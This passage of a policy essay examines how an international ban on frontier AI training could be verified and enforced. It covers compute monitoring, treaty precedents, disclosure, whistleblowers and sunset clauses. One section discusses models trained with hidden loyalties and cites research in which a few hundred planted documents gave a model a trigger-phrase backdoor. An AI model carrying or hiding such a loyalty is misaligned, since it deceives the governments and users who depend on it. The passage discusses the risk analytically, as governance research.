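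Limiting the data that flows between groups of chips could help distinguish training a model from running one. Chips that answer questions mainly exchange text, whereas chips that train a model together have to share very large updates. At ten megabytes a second, a group of chips would need more than a day to send a single full update for a trillion-parameter model. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit connections with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code. The limits would become less effective as developers learned to train models with less communication.

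Auditors could also record what a data centre does and rerun some of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal from Oxford, would put a device on every cable that connects the chips to the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor would keep the fingerprints and later demand the original data for a few randomly chosen jobs. A secure facility would check that the data matched the fingerprints and that the jobs followed the rules. A separate gateway would remove hidden signals that the fingerprints could not capture.

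Random checks can be effective even if auditors rerun very few jobs. If they rerun one in a thousand, an owner who disguises 100 forbidden jobs as permitted ones has about a 10% chance of getting caught. With 1,000 disguised jobs the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it exceeds 99%. Training a large model would normally take far more than 5,000 small jobs. The owner could lower the chance of getting caught by combining them into a few very large ones, so the auditors would also have to prevent that.

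In 2024, Scher and Thiergart saw the need to repeat the work on computers that both countries trusted as a major obstacle for auditors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, proposes repeating it on several different systems instead. This is promising, though the paper also calls for physical monitoring, isolation from outside networks and regular wiping of the chips' memory. In a first test by the hardware firm Amodo Design, a wipe that the owner could prove to an outsider took about a day.

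Amodo has also assessed the 17 pieces of engineering that Plan A's recording system requires. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one of the recording devices, Amodo rated only four as active. Most of the others had not started or were not on track. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that the unfinished work includes large-scale physical inspection and monitoring, and doubts that governments could go from prototypes to near-total coverage in about three years.

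These assessments fit the estimate of a few years in *Verification for International AI Governance* better than the estimate of one to two years in Astral Codex Ten, unless governments spend far more on the work. A ban that began in early 2027 would have to rely mostly on inspectors walking through data centres and on switching off chips they could not check.

Even a finished system would require trust in some of its parts, among which Friedman mentions the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what they find. Verification researchers hope to reduce the danger by combining several largely independent methods, some built into the chips, some attached to them and some based on human sources. An enforcer might defeat one of these quite easily, but defeating all of them for years would be much harder.

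### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped create the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's official documents. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the 1970s that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued for well over a decade after the treaty took effect in 1975.

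The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

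The Soviet Union was not an enforcer in the sense used here, because a depositary has no power to enforce a treaty. But the case shows that a government can champion a ban in public, run a huge programme that violates it, and keep the details secret for years. A secret AI project might need fewer people, although its data centre would be easier to see than a laboratory that looked like a vaccine factory.

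Inspections eventually helped a little. British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991 and found strong signs of weapons work, despite obstruction by their hosts. That December, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, visited American sites with a Soviet team. He had believed that the United States had a secret programme of its own, but he later said that the trip convinced him it did not. Reciprocal inspection can therefore expose cheating and also remove an excuse for it, at least when the other country is innocent.

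In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to further visits. The arrangement broke down a few years later, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. An AI ban that exempted military data centres from full inspection would leave a similar gap.

### American national-security exceptions

The United States has accepted international inspections while keeping the right to refuse them. Its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took effect in 2009, gives the agency wider access to nuclear sites and information. However, the American version has a national-security exclusion, which the government can use at its own discretion to withhold access to activities of direct national-security significance and to related places and information.

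The non-proliferation treaty allowed the United States to keep its nuclear weapons, so the inspectors were not trying to find out whether it had a bomb, and the exclusion did little damage to the treaty's purpose. An equivalent exclusion in an AI ban would do far more damage, because the ban would forbid everyone, including the enforcer's military, from training the same models.

The chemical weapons treaty is a closer comparison, since it bans the weapons for all its members. The 1998 American law that implements it lets the president deny an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national-security interests. The treaty gives members no such right to refuse a challenge inspection. The Senate also insisted that no samples collected in the country go to foreign laboratories for analysis.

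Scher and colleagues cite the same 1998 law as a precedent for making private companies obey an AI agreement. It is a good one, but it also shows how a legislature can weaken an inspection system after diplomats finish negotiating. Congress could pass a similar law for data centres even if the AI agreement contained no founders' veto. The other parties could insist on seeing each country's implementing law before declaring their own chips.

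These exceptions do not prove that the United States was hiding anything. It destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023, under international supervision. But foreign governments had to rely partly on American good faith, and they might be less willing to do so if hidden activity could give the United States a permanent lead.

### Reciprocal inspection under New START

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows that rival powers can accept inspections that neither can veto in a council. From 2011, each country could inspect the other's declared bases and facilities up to 18 times a year. The visiting country chose the site at short notice, and its inspectors could select a missile and check how many warheads it carried. The two countries conducted 328 inspections in total.

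New START's inspections are strong evidence that great powers will sometimes open sensitive military sites to each other. Negotiators of an AI ban could give each founder a similar annual quota of inspections that needed no vote. However, New START's inspectors could visit only declared facilities, and the United States and Russia looked for hidden weapons mainly with satellites and other intelligence. An AI ban's quota would also have to cover undeclared sites. Governments would be more reluctant to accept those inspections, partly because a rival could use them for spying.

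Inspections under New START depended on political relations, and the treaty's design could not prevent this. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

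Astral Codex Ten considers such arms treaties the clearest precedent for Plan A, and argues that because they eventually collapsed, the plan should finish its work within a decade or two. New START's inspections lasted only nine years before the pause, whereas Plan A would have to last until about 2040. According to Friedman, Plan A's designers estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

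The United States had no proof that Russia was hiding warheads, but in January 2023 it formally reported that Russia was violating the treaty by blocking inspections. Under the MIRI draft, however, a founder would have the right to veto a challenge inspection, so the other countries could not cite the refusal itself as a violation.

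## What must the enforcer disclose, and would disclosure restrain it?

If a founder can refuse an inspection, other countries have to rely on what they can observe from outside, what the founder reveals and what its officials leak. A treaty could require the enforcer to reveal more, either to its treaty partners or to everyone.

A partner government that receives inspection data can compare them with its own intelligence. If it finds a violation, it can withhold chip-making equipment or refuse to renew a chip licence, but it can also keep quiet in return for a favour. The public is too large to bribe, and it includes scientists who may notice what busy officials miss, as well as journalists, judges and voters in the enforcer's own country. But it has no such leverage over a foreign power, and smugglers and secret laboratories can read whatever the public can. Disclosure to partner governments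 or the public will not restrain an enforcer that nobody can punish afterwards.

### The Protective Action Statement

Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, a state that takes Protective Action must publish a Protective Action Statement that explains the protective purpose, identifies the AI activities and assets under attack, and sets out the conditions for stopping. The state must also promise to stop once those conditions are met.

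Disclosing the purpose of an attack would make some abuses easier to recognise. If the United States announced that it was bombing a data centre to stop a training run, and then bombed a port or kept bombing after the owner had surrendered the chips, anyone could see that its actions didn't match its stated purpose.

The required disclosure would be less useful against a false accusation, because Article XII requires the acting state to have credible evidence but not to publish it. When US Secretary of State Colin Powell made the mistaken case against Iraq to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he showed satellite photographs and played intercepted conversations, which is more than a Protective Action Statement would require.

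The state may also delay its statement until "security permits", and it decides when that is. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for Protective Action. This program, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2010, and neither government has officially admitted responsibility. An enforcer that sabotaged a training run in the same way could claim for decades that it was too early to explain. A fixed deadline, with the evidence going to a confidential panel, would make this harder.

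The duty to disclose applies only to Protective Actions, so an enforcer that used chip tracking to spy on a rival's companies would not have to publish anything.

### Open research under Plan A

Plan A would make far more information public. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency", under which companies could develop new models only in special research data centres. American and Chinese auditors would make sure these sites logged everything. Code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning would go into an internal database, and anyone could request material from it. Everything that left a site would also go into a free public database. Outsiders could rent chips in the data centres and run their own experiments, even on a half-trained model.

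The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would stay secret, as would some of the training data and settings. To make the weights harder to steal, each site would send out only about one megabyte of data a second. At one byte per parameter, copying out a trillion-parameter model would take nearly 12 days, even using the whole connection. But sending out a description of a new training method could take less than a second.

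One aim of this openness is to prevent hidden loyalties. A developer might train a model that seems neutral but secretly serves a president or a company, and governments and armies might then come to depend on it. If every step of training left a public record, the developer would have to hide the loyalty from rival companies and foreign scientists. According to the transparency plan, this "basically kills this threat" unless the American and Chinese governments conspire to keep secrets from everyone else. An evaluator at the AI testing organisation METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, claims only that it would make hidden loyalties "much harder" to insert.

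The weaker claim is easier to defend, because nobody could inspect the secret part of the training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. About the same number worked for every model size they tried, up to 13 billion parameters. A loyalty is much more complicated than gibberish, but a developer might not need to hide much data to create one. Outsiders could test the finished model for favouritism, though they would have to guess what triggers it.

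Open research would also help people check the regulators. Under Plan A, American and Chinese officials would jointly ban the most dangerous lines of research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, written by the plan's designers, argues that anyone could check the officials' work because the evidence behind each ban would be public. If the officials banned a harmless method because a European company was ahead in it, outside scientists could point this out.

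The public record would cover how companies develop models but contain little about how customers use them. Plan A protects the privacy of most users, with good reason. If an intelligence agency used an approved model to identify people in photographs of a protest, the public database might contain no trace of it. Open research therefore guards better against a covert exemption than against the misuse of approved models.

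The METR evaluator likes the idea of full openness but expects governments to settle for outside auditors, because openness would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. Such audits can be limited. For METR's recent report on the risks of AI companies' models, its staff had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. An intelligence agency would probably be less helpful than the companies were.

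### Whistleblowers and asylum

Insiders may reveal information that the enforcer withholds. Article X of the MIRI draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, such as a hidden data centre or a false declaration. Governments may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them, and confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from reporting. The parties must also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents and help them leave safely. As Scher and colleagues point out, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does not protect informants from their own governments. The precedents they cite for asylum include a 1949 American law that let in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families.

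These protections are weaker when the whistleblower accuses a founder. They cover reports to the coalition or a member government, but not to a newspaper. The technical body must normally keep a whistleblower's identity secret, yet it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If an American engineer reported a secret American data centre, Washington might have the report the next day. Even without a name, the details could identify the engineer, because few people would have known about the site. The drafters could solve this by barring the technical body from sharing such reports with the accused government.

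The engineer could go directly to Chinese officials instead, but American prosecutors might well treat that as espionage, whatever the treaty said. Punishing the engineer would be a further violation, but the United States could veto the Council's finding.

The chance that somebody reports a project depends heavily on how many people are in it. If each member independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 people has a 63% chance of exposure within a year, while one with ten people has about a 10% chance.

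Even 1% may be much too high for carefully chosen staff. By the time Pasechnik defected, 14 years into the treaty, the staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme had worked well over 100,000 years between them. But AI researchers can usually travel more freely than Soviet scientists could. Scher and colleagues also hope some would speak up because they feared superintelligence themselves.

### Why governments keep evidence secret

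Publishing evidence helps to incriminate a violator, but it also shows violators what to change. They may switch to another phone network, move a laboratory or imprison an informant. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma and illustrate it with the spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba that the United States published in October 1962. The photographs won President Kennedy support at home and showed that the Soviet Union had broken its word, but they also showed the Soviets how American intelligence worked. The following March, the director of the CIA circulated a study which found that the disclosures had damaged the country's ability to collect intelligence. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear programme, but did not disclose them.

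The political scientists Carnegie and Carson think international bodies can ease the dilemma by acting as a "bank vault". A government gives a body its evidence in confidence, and the body analyses and acts on it without releasing it widely. They tested this in *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) with new data on intelligence given to the IAEA. They found that stronger protection for secrets led governments to share more and led to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Acton, in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014), considers sharing risky for intelligence agencies and inspectors but critical to verification.

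An enforcer would still choose which secrets to share. The United States could give the technical body photographs of a Chinese site and say nothing about a similar one in an allied country. Carnegie and Carson accept that confidentiality gives well-informed states subtle influence.

An enforcer may also keep quiet about violations to protect the ban itself. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a set of rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Enforcers who understand this expose violations selectively. If the enforcer of an AI ban said nothing about a suspicious site, outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting a source, the ban or a friend, or had found nothing wrong.

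The MIRI draft has a vault of this kind, but only the two founders may see everything in it. Another party that raises a concern gets whatever relevant information the Council considers "appropriate". The Director-General may publish details if doing so might reduce the chance of human extinction, but either founder could presumably veto the decision. Brazil, for example, might therefore have to rely largely on China's word when deciding whether to sanction the United States.

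The founders' access could also discourage other countries from sharing intelligence. If Japan reported a hidden Chinese data centre to the technical body, the report would go to Beijing, perhaps with clues to its source. Japan might prefer to tell only the United States, which would then control what everyone else learned.

Secrecy about research is meant to stop forbidden methods from spreading. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough estimates of how much progress in algorithms would leak under three arrangements.

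| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% |
| Keep research behind a security boundary, but let staff go home and auditors publish edited reports | 47% |
| Keep staff and auditors on site and let no research findings out | 14% |

Plan A favors the first option because its designers, who say they are not security experts, worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. By its estimates, moving from the second option to the first would increase leaks by less than half, and outsiders could check the research themselves.

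The MIRI draft would forbid anyone from publishing or teaching banned methods. This makes more sense under a halt, when even a slow secret project could eventually get ahead. But it would also restrict critics of the enforcer. A scientist who found that the enforcer was using a banned method could report it confidentially, but could not publish the method as proof.

### The nuclear test-ban network

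Other countries would depend less on the founders if they received the raw data themselves. The monitoring network for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests works this way. Just over 300 of its planned 337 stations and laboratories are running. Between them, the stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles and gases.

The host countries own and operate the stations under the authority of the treaty organisation in Vienna. The stations send their readings to a data centre there, which makes the raw data and its own analysis available to every member. The centre estimates where and when an event happened, but leaves each government to decide whether it was a nuclear test. A small country with a few good seismologists can therefore reach its own conclusion.

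Independent analysis has corrected a great power before. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had tested a weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used recordings from several countries to show that the event had happened under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. By November, the US government had dropped the accusation.

Because hosts own the stations, they can also stop sending data. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site killed at least five people, and several Russian radiation-monitoring stations then stopped transmitting. Stations elsewhere had recorded the explosion, so Russia could not hide it, and other members noticed that the Russian data were missing.

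The network is less useful for very small explosions. In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The head of the test-ban organisation replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that it can only reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Other countries could rule out a large test, but they still had to decide whether to believe the United States about a smaller one.

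The treaty has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but the network operates anyway. Countries could similarly start sharing data about AI before they agree on a ban.

### Why AI work is harder to observe

A distant sensor can reveal much more about a nuclear explosion than about a training run.

| | Nuclear test | Forbidden training run |
|---|---|---|
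| What escapes from the site | Shock waves, sound and sometimes radioactive gas | Heat |
| Where others can detect it | Thousands of kilometres away | From a satellite, if the site is large |
| What looks similar | Earthquakes and mine blasts, which experts can usually distinguish | A legal data centre of the same size |
| How the owner can hide it | Use a small bomb or explode it in a large cavern | Use fewer chips for longer, or disguise the work at a declared site |

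Forbidden research is even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and intelligence agencies might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But a handful of people developing a different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, in which case sensors would find nothing.

An AI ban could still copy the way the test-ban network shares data. Meters at declared data centres could send power readings to the founders and all other members at the same time. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, so if a site declared 10,000 but drew 20 megawatts, any member could ask for an explanation. Every member would also notice if a meter stopped transmitting. Governments would probably resist including military sites, but they might accept meters there more readily than foreign inspectors.

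## Do sunset clauses make emergency powers end?

Even if electricity readings and inspection reports showed every member of an AI ban that the enforcer no longer needed some of its powers, someone would still have to take those powers away. Under a sunset clause, a power lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it. The clause shifts the burden of winning a vote from critics who want to end the power to the enforcer that wants to keep it.

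### What happens if nobody can agree

Rival governments often fail to agree, so the default, meaning what happens if they make no decision, matters more than the date.

| Type of rule | What happens without agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power ends | Emergency rule changes in the MIRI draft |
| Power that lasts until revoked | The power continues | UN sanctions on Iraq from 1990 |
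| Review date | The members meet, and the power continues | Review conferences in the MIRI draft |

Suppose two founders share control of a surveillance power, and each has an independent 80% chance of wanting to keep it in any given year. If the power lapses each year unless both renew it, it has a 64% chance of surviving each year and an 89% chance of ending within five years. If it continues until both agree to revoke it, the same preferences give it only an 18% chance of ending within five years.

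When the founders cannot agree, the best default depends on the rule. Keeping the old training limit is safer than raising it, but scientists are better off if the power to read their emails ends.

### End dates in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft's main sunset clause ends emergency rule changes after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. It covers changes to the training limits, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of forbidden research. A deadlock in the Council could therefore bring back an unsafe training limit, but it could also free scientists from a research ban that the Director-General had imposed without good reason.

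The article doesn't explicitly bar the Director-General from issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day, which would make the time limit almost meaningless. Nor does it require emergency changes to tighten the rules. If the Director-General suspended the training limit for thirty days, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform about 10²⁶ operations in that time, or 100 times the normal limit, and the resulting model would still exist after the change lapsed. Either founder could veto the suspension, but the veto would offer no protection if both wanted it.

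The review conferences, held every three years, have no power to end anything. Scher and colleagues model them on the conferences that review the nuclear non-proliferation treaty every five years. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document, and the nuclear treaty continued unchanged.

Protective Actions have no fixed end date either. They must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up its chips, or when the attacking state decides that the threat has gone. If certification needs the Council's consent, a founder could block it and keep attacking. If each operation instead ended after two weeks unless a majority of uninvolved members renewed it, the attacker would need their support to continue.

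The agreement itself has unlimited duration. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it alone judges whether they have. A withdrawing party must give up its chip clusters and either remove its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable it. Belgium probably could not avoid this, but the United States would keep its seat on the Council during its twelve months' notice and could withhold its consent to any plan for the equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, since even UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the non-proliferation treaty.

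### Should the ban itself expire?

Advocates of a ban have good reasons to resist an early expiry date. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, so any date chosen now could arrive before the research is finished. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) adds that developers who expected the ban to end could spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. The date would also give everyone with a financial interest an obvious time to lobby.

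Finke still recommends ending the agreement after five years, because governments are more likely to join if they can see a way out. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives a great deal of power to any government that wants to resume the race, since it could presumably refuse both. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead require agreement from only some of the parties.

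Miotti (2023) proposes the opposite default in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Governments would review the limits every year, but an international agency could lift the moratorium only if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. A deadlock would leave the ban in place. However, the same agency would research very powerful AI, so it would be judging whether its own work could go further.

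Finke also disagrees with Scher and colleagues about how much warning a departing country should give. Finke suggests four months, about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider was catching up. Twelve months is safer if the departing country is the enforcer, because other countries would have dismantled their own projects and would need the time to prepare.

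Plan A has a target date of about 2040 instead of an expiry date. Astral Codex Ten says that governments would then give trustworthy AIs the final say over dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and should wait until 2100 for superintelligence if those AIs advised it. Most countries would have had little part in designing those AIs.

Weaker countries may want an expiry date because renewal gives them something to bargain with. The non-proliferation treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for promises that included a test-ban treaty and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has never taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Those countries can still complain at review conferences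 but can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire.

An AI ban could give them some of this leverage without risking a sudden return to the race. The training limits, chip registers and routine monitoring would continue until the members agreed to relax them. More intrusive powers, such as intercepting researchers' messages or entering foreign networks, would lapse every year or two. Renewing a power used mainly against third countries would require votes from those countries, because the two founders might readily renew it for each other.

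The difficulty is deciding which powers the ban can do without. If the right to search undeclared buildings lapsed, a secret project could start the next day. The treaty could provide a weaker fallback, such as searches with a judge's permission, so that a failed renewal vote reduced the enforcer's powers without removing them all. A founder would then also have less to gain from blocking a renewal to win a trade concession.

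### Britain's temporary terrorism law

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974*, which let the government ban organisations, exclude suspects from Great Britain and detain people for longer without charge. These powers would expire after six months unless the Home Secretary continued them by order. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, started the first renewal on 1 May 1975, four weeks before the deadline, according to Hansard (1975), the parliamentary record.

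Parliament replaced the law with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The National Council for Civil Liberties newsletter *Prevention of Terrorism Act* (1984) described the early renewals as almost routine. That changed in 1982, when the opposition Labour Party abstained and the government appointed Lord Jellicoe to review the law. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989* let ministers revive a lapsed power by order, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament but without a new law.

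The annual vote did make it easy to drop a power. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* left out the power to exclude people from parts of the United Kingdom, which the government had allowed to lapse in 1998. But in July 2000, two years after the Good Friday Agreement brought peace to Northern Ireland, Parliament made most of the powers permanent. A review replaced the sunset clause, and Parliament would still receive an annual report on how the law was working, according to the Home Office's explanatory notes, *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000).

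### France's state of emergency

The French government declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks in and around Paris that killed 130 people. Under French law, a state of emergency ends after twelve days unless parliament passes a law to extend it. The emergency allowed officials to search homes and confine people to their towns without a judge's approval. Within weeks, officials had used their emergency powers to put at least two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference.

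The French parliament extended the emergency six times. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said it would end later that month. That evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months. Few politicians would want to explain why they had let an emergency power lapse just before an attack. A government that ended a search for hidden chips would take a similar risk.

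The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a law signed two days earlier had put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still restrict suspects' movements and close places of worship, and could search homes if a judge agreed. These powers had their own sunset clause and were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them for seven months and then made them permanent in July 2021. The sunset clauses secured some limits, such as the judge's role in searches, but the government kept much of what it had gained in the emergency.

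### Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, made it much easier for the FBI to obtain business records in terrorism and espionage investigations. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it. Without the public's knowledge, the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the law. He could not reveal the classified details, and Congress extended Section 215 for another four years.

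Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked the programme's existence in June 2013. When Section 215 next came up for renewal, in 2015, its supporters could not get a simple extension through the Senate. It lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. No majority had voted to abolish it when it expired again on 15 March 2020, because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a new version.

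Even then, the government could use Section 215 for investigations that had begun before the deadline. For new ones, the law reverted to a narrower version from before 2001. The sunset clause forced a real debate only after someone broke the law to tell the public how the government was using Section 215. An enforcer of an AI ban that kept its methods secret could probably also win renewals without such a debate.

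### Do renewal votes lead to real review?

Studies of Britain and Australia mostly conclude that sunset clauses do not make emergency powers end. PSA Parliaments' *Do Sunset Clauses Work* (2016) summarises research finding that the clauses in three British and two Australian anti-terrorism laws did not help parliament hold the government to account. Only 13 MPs attended the first renewal debate on Britain's 2005 terrorism law, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, and procedure often limits such debates to 90 minutes. In October 2016, the House of Commons renewed another set of powers over terrorism suspects without any debate. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) notes that the House of Lords, by contrast, has twice defied the convention against voting down renewal orders.

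In Australia, AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would decide whether the intelligence service kept its power to detain people for questioning, whatever an independent review found. The prediction was slightly too pessimistic. The reviewer recommended abolishing the detention power, which the service had never used, and parliament did so in 2020, but it also expanded the power to question people.

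A sunset clause might also help a bad law to pass. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) describes the worry that it serves as a "spoonful of sugar" for legislators who would otherwise object. In an experiment, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked people how strongly they supported various laws, some with sunset clauses. The clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. This is weak evidence about treaties, but it suggests that an expiry date would not reliably win over opponents of an AI ban.

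In practice, Congress often leaves old powers alone, despite the common objection, given in Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets*, that it doesn't need sunset clauses because it can change a law whenever it likes. It authorised wars against the perpetrators of the September 2001 attacks and against Iraq without setting end dates. Presidents later used the first authorisation against groups that did not exist in 2001, and Congress did not repeal the second until December 2025. Lauenroth's *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (2025) argues that sunset clauses would almost certainly have produced a narrower authorisation against terrorism, and cites the repeated renewals of Section 702, another American surveillance power, as evidence that they improve debate. "Almost certainly" seems too strong given the British and French experience, but a required vote would at least have given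 critics regular chances to bargain.

Sunset clauses seem to work best when the people who can block renewal don't benefit from the power. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* recounts that America's Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired on 3 March 1801. That was the last day of John Adams's presidency, and the opponents the law had targeted were about to take office. But in Britain, the government that used the terrorism powers usually had the votes to renew them. Two rival founders of an AI ban would find it harder to renew a power that either disliked.

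### The reverse veto and snapback

The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq show how much the default matters when rivals share control. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a trade embargo with no end date. The following year, it made lifting the ban on Iraqi exports conditional on disarmament. Ending the sanctions required a new resolution, so any permanent member could keep them in force with a veto, which lawyers call a reverse veto.

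The UN Security Council was supposed to review its embargo on Iraq every 60 days, but these reviews could not overcome American and British opposition to lifting it. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. Iraq had by then destroyed most of its forbidden weapons, though it had obstructed the inspectors trying to confirm this. The embargo needed no renewal, while a scheme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food had to be renewed every six months. The Council lifted the general trade sanctions in May 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown the government.

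Partly in response to this, the Council began to put time limits on many new sanctions. An arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea expired in May 2001, a year after it began. But time limits let a single permanent member end measures that nearly everyone else wants to keep. In August 2023, Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali. In March 2024, it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, from which it was reportedly buying weapons. Those sanctions had no end date and remained in force, but the UN lost its main investigators. An AI ban could fail in the same way if its limits were permanent but its inspectors' mandate had to be renewed.

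The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the reverse veto on purpose. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the agreement could report a serious Iranian violation, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China might have vetoed new sanctions, but they could not veto the return of the old ones.

Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid, so the rule could not make every country apply the restored sanctions.

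Snapback could also restrain an enforcer. If other members accused it of misusing its access to foreign data centres, that access could end after 30 days unless a majority voted to continue it. The enforcer could not veto the suspension, because it would take effect without a vote. The treaty would have to require several accusers, or one hostile country could repeatedly interrupt inspections.

Deadlines can also encourage people to use a power before they lose it. The European governments' right to trigger snapback would have expired on 18 October 2025, which gave them a reason to act when they did. An enforcer whose authority to sabotage data centres was about to lapse might likewise attack a suspicious site early. A rule allowing it to finish an investigation already under way would reduce this pressure, but the rule would need its own firm time limit.

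### What remains after a power expires

A sunset clause ends a power but cannot erase the results of using it. If American inspectors spent five years in Chinese data centres, American planners would still know where the buildings were and how to cut off their electricity after the inspections ended. Analysts who had learned to trace chip purchases could use the same skills to trace political donations. A narrow AI tool trained on inspection records would keep what it had learned even if someone deleted the records.

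Copied software is especially hard to remove, as the NSA found when its EternalBlue exploit leaked. The enforcer could destroy its official copy in front of foreign inspectors and keep another in a safe, and the inspectors could not prove that no other copies exist.

Encryption could help with data that the enforcer had never held in readable form. The members could encrypt inspection records and divide the key among five members, so that any three could unlock a record together. If three of them destroyed their shares when the power expired, the other two could not open the archive or any copy of it. This would not protect records that the members had already unlocked and copied.

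## What would stop the tools from being used against rival states?

An enforcer could use what it knew about foreign data centres against a rival long before any sunset clause took effect. It might use inspections as cover for spying, invent violations, or accuse the rival of violations that it tolerated in friendly countries. It might also withhold AI chips that the rival's economy needed. Governments have already misused weapons inspections and banking networks in similar ways.

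### Spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

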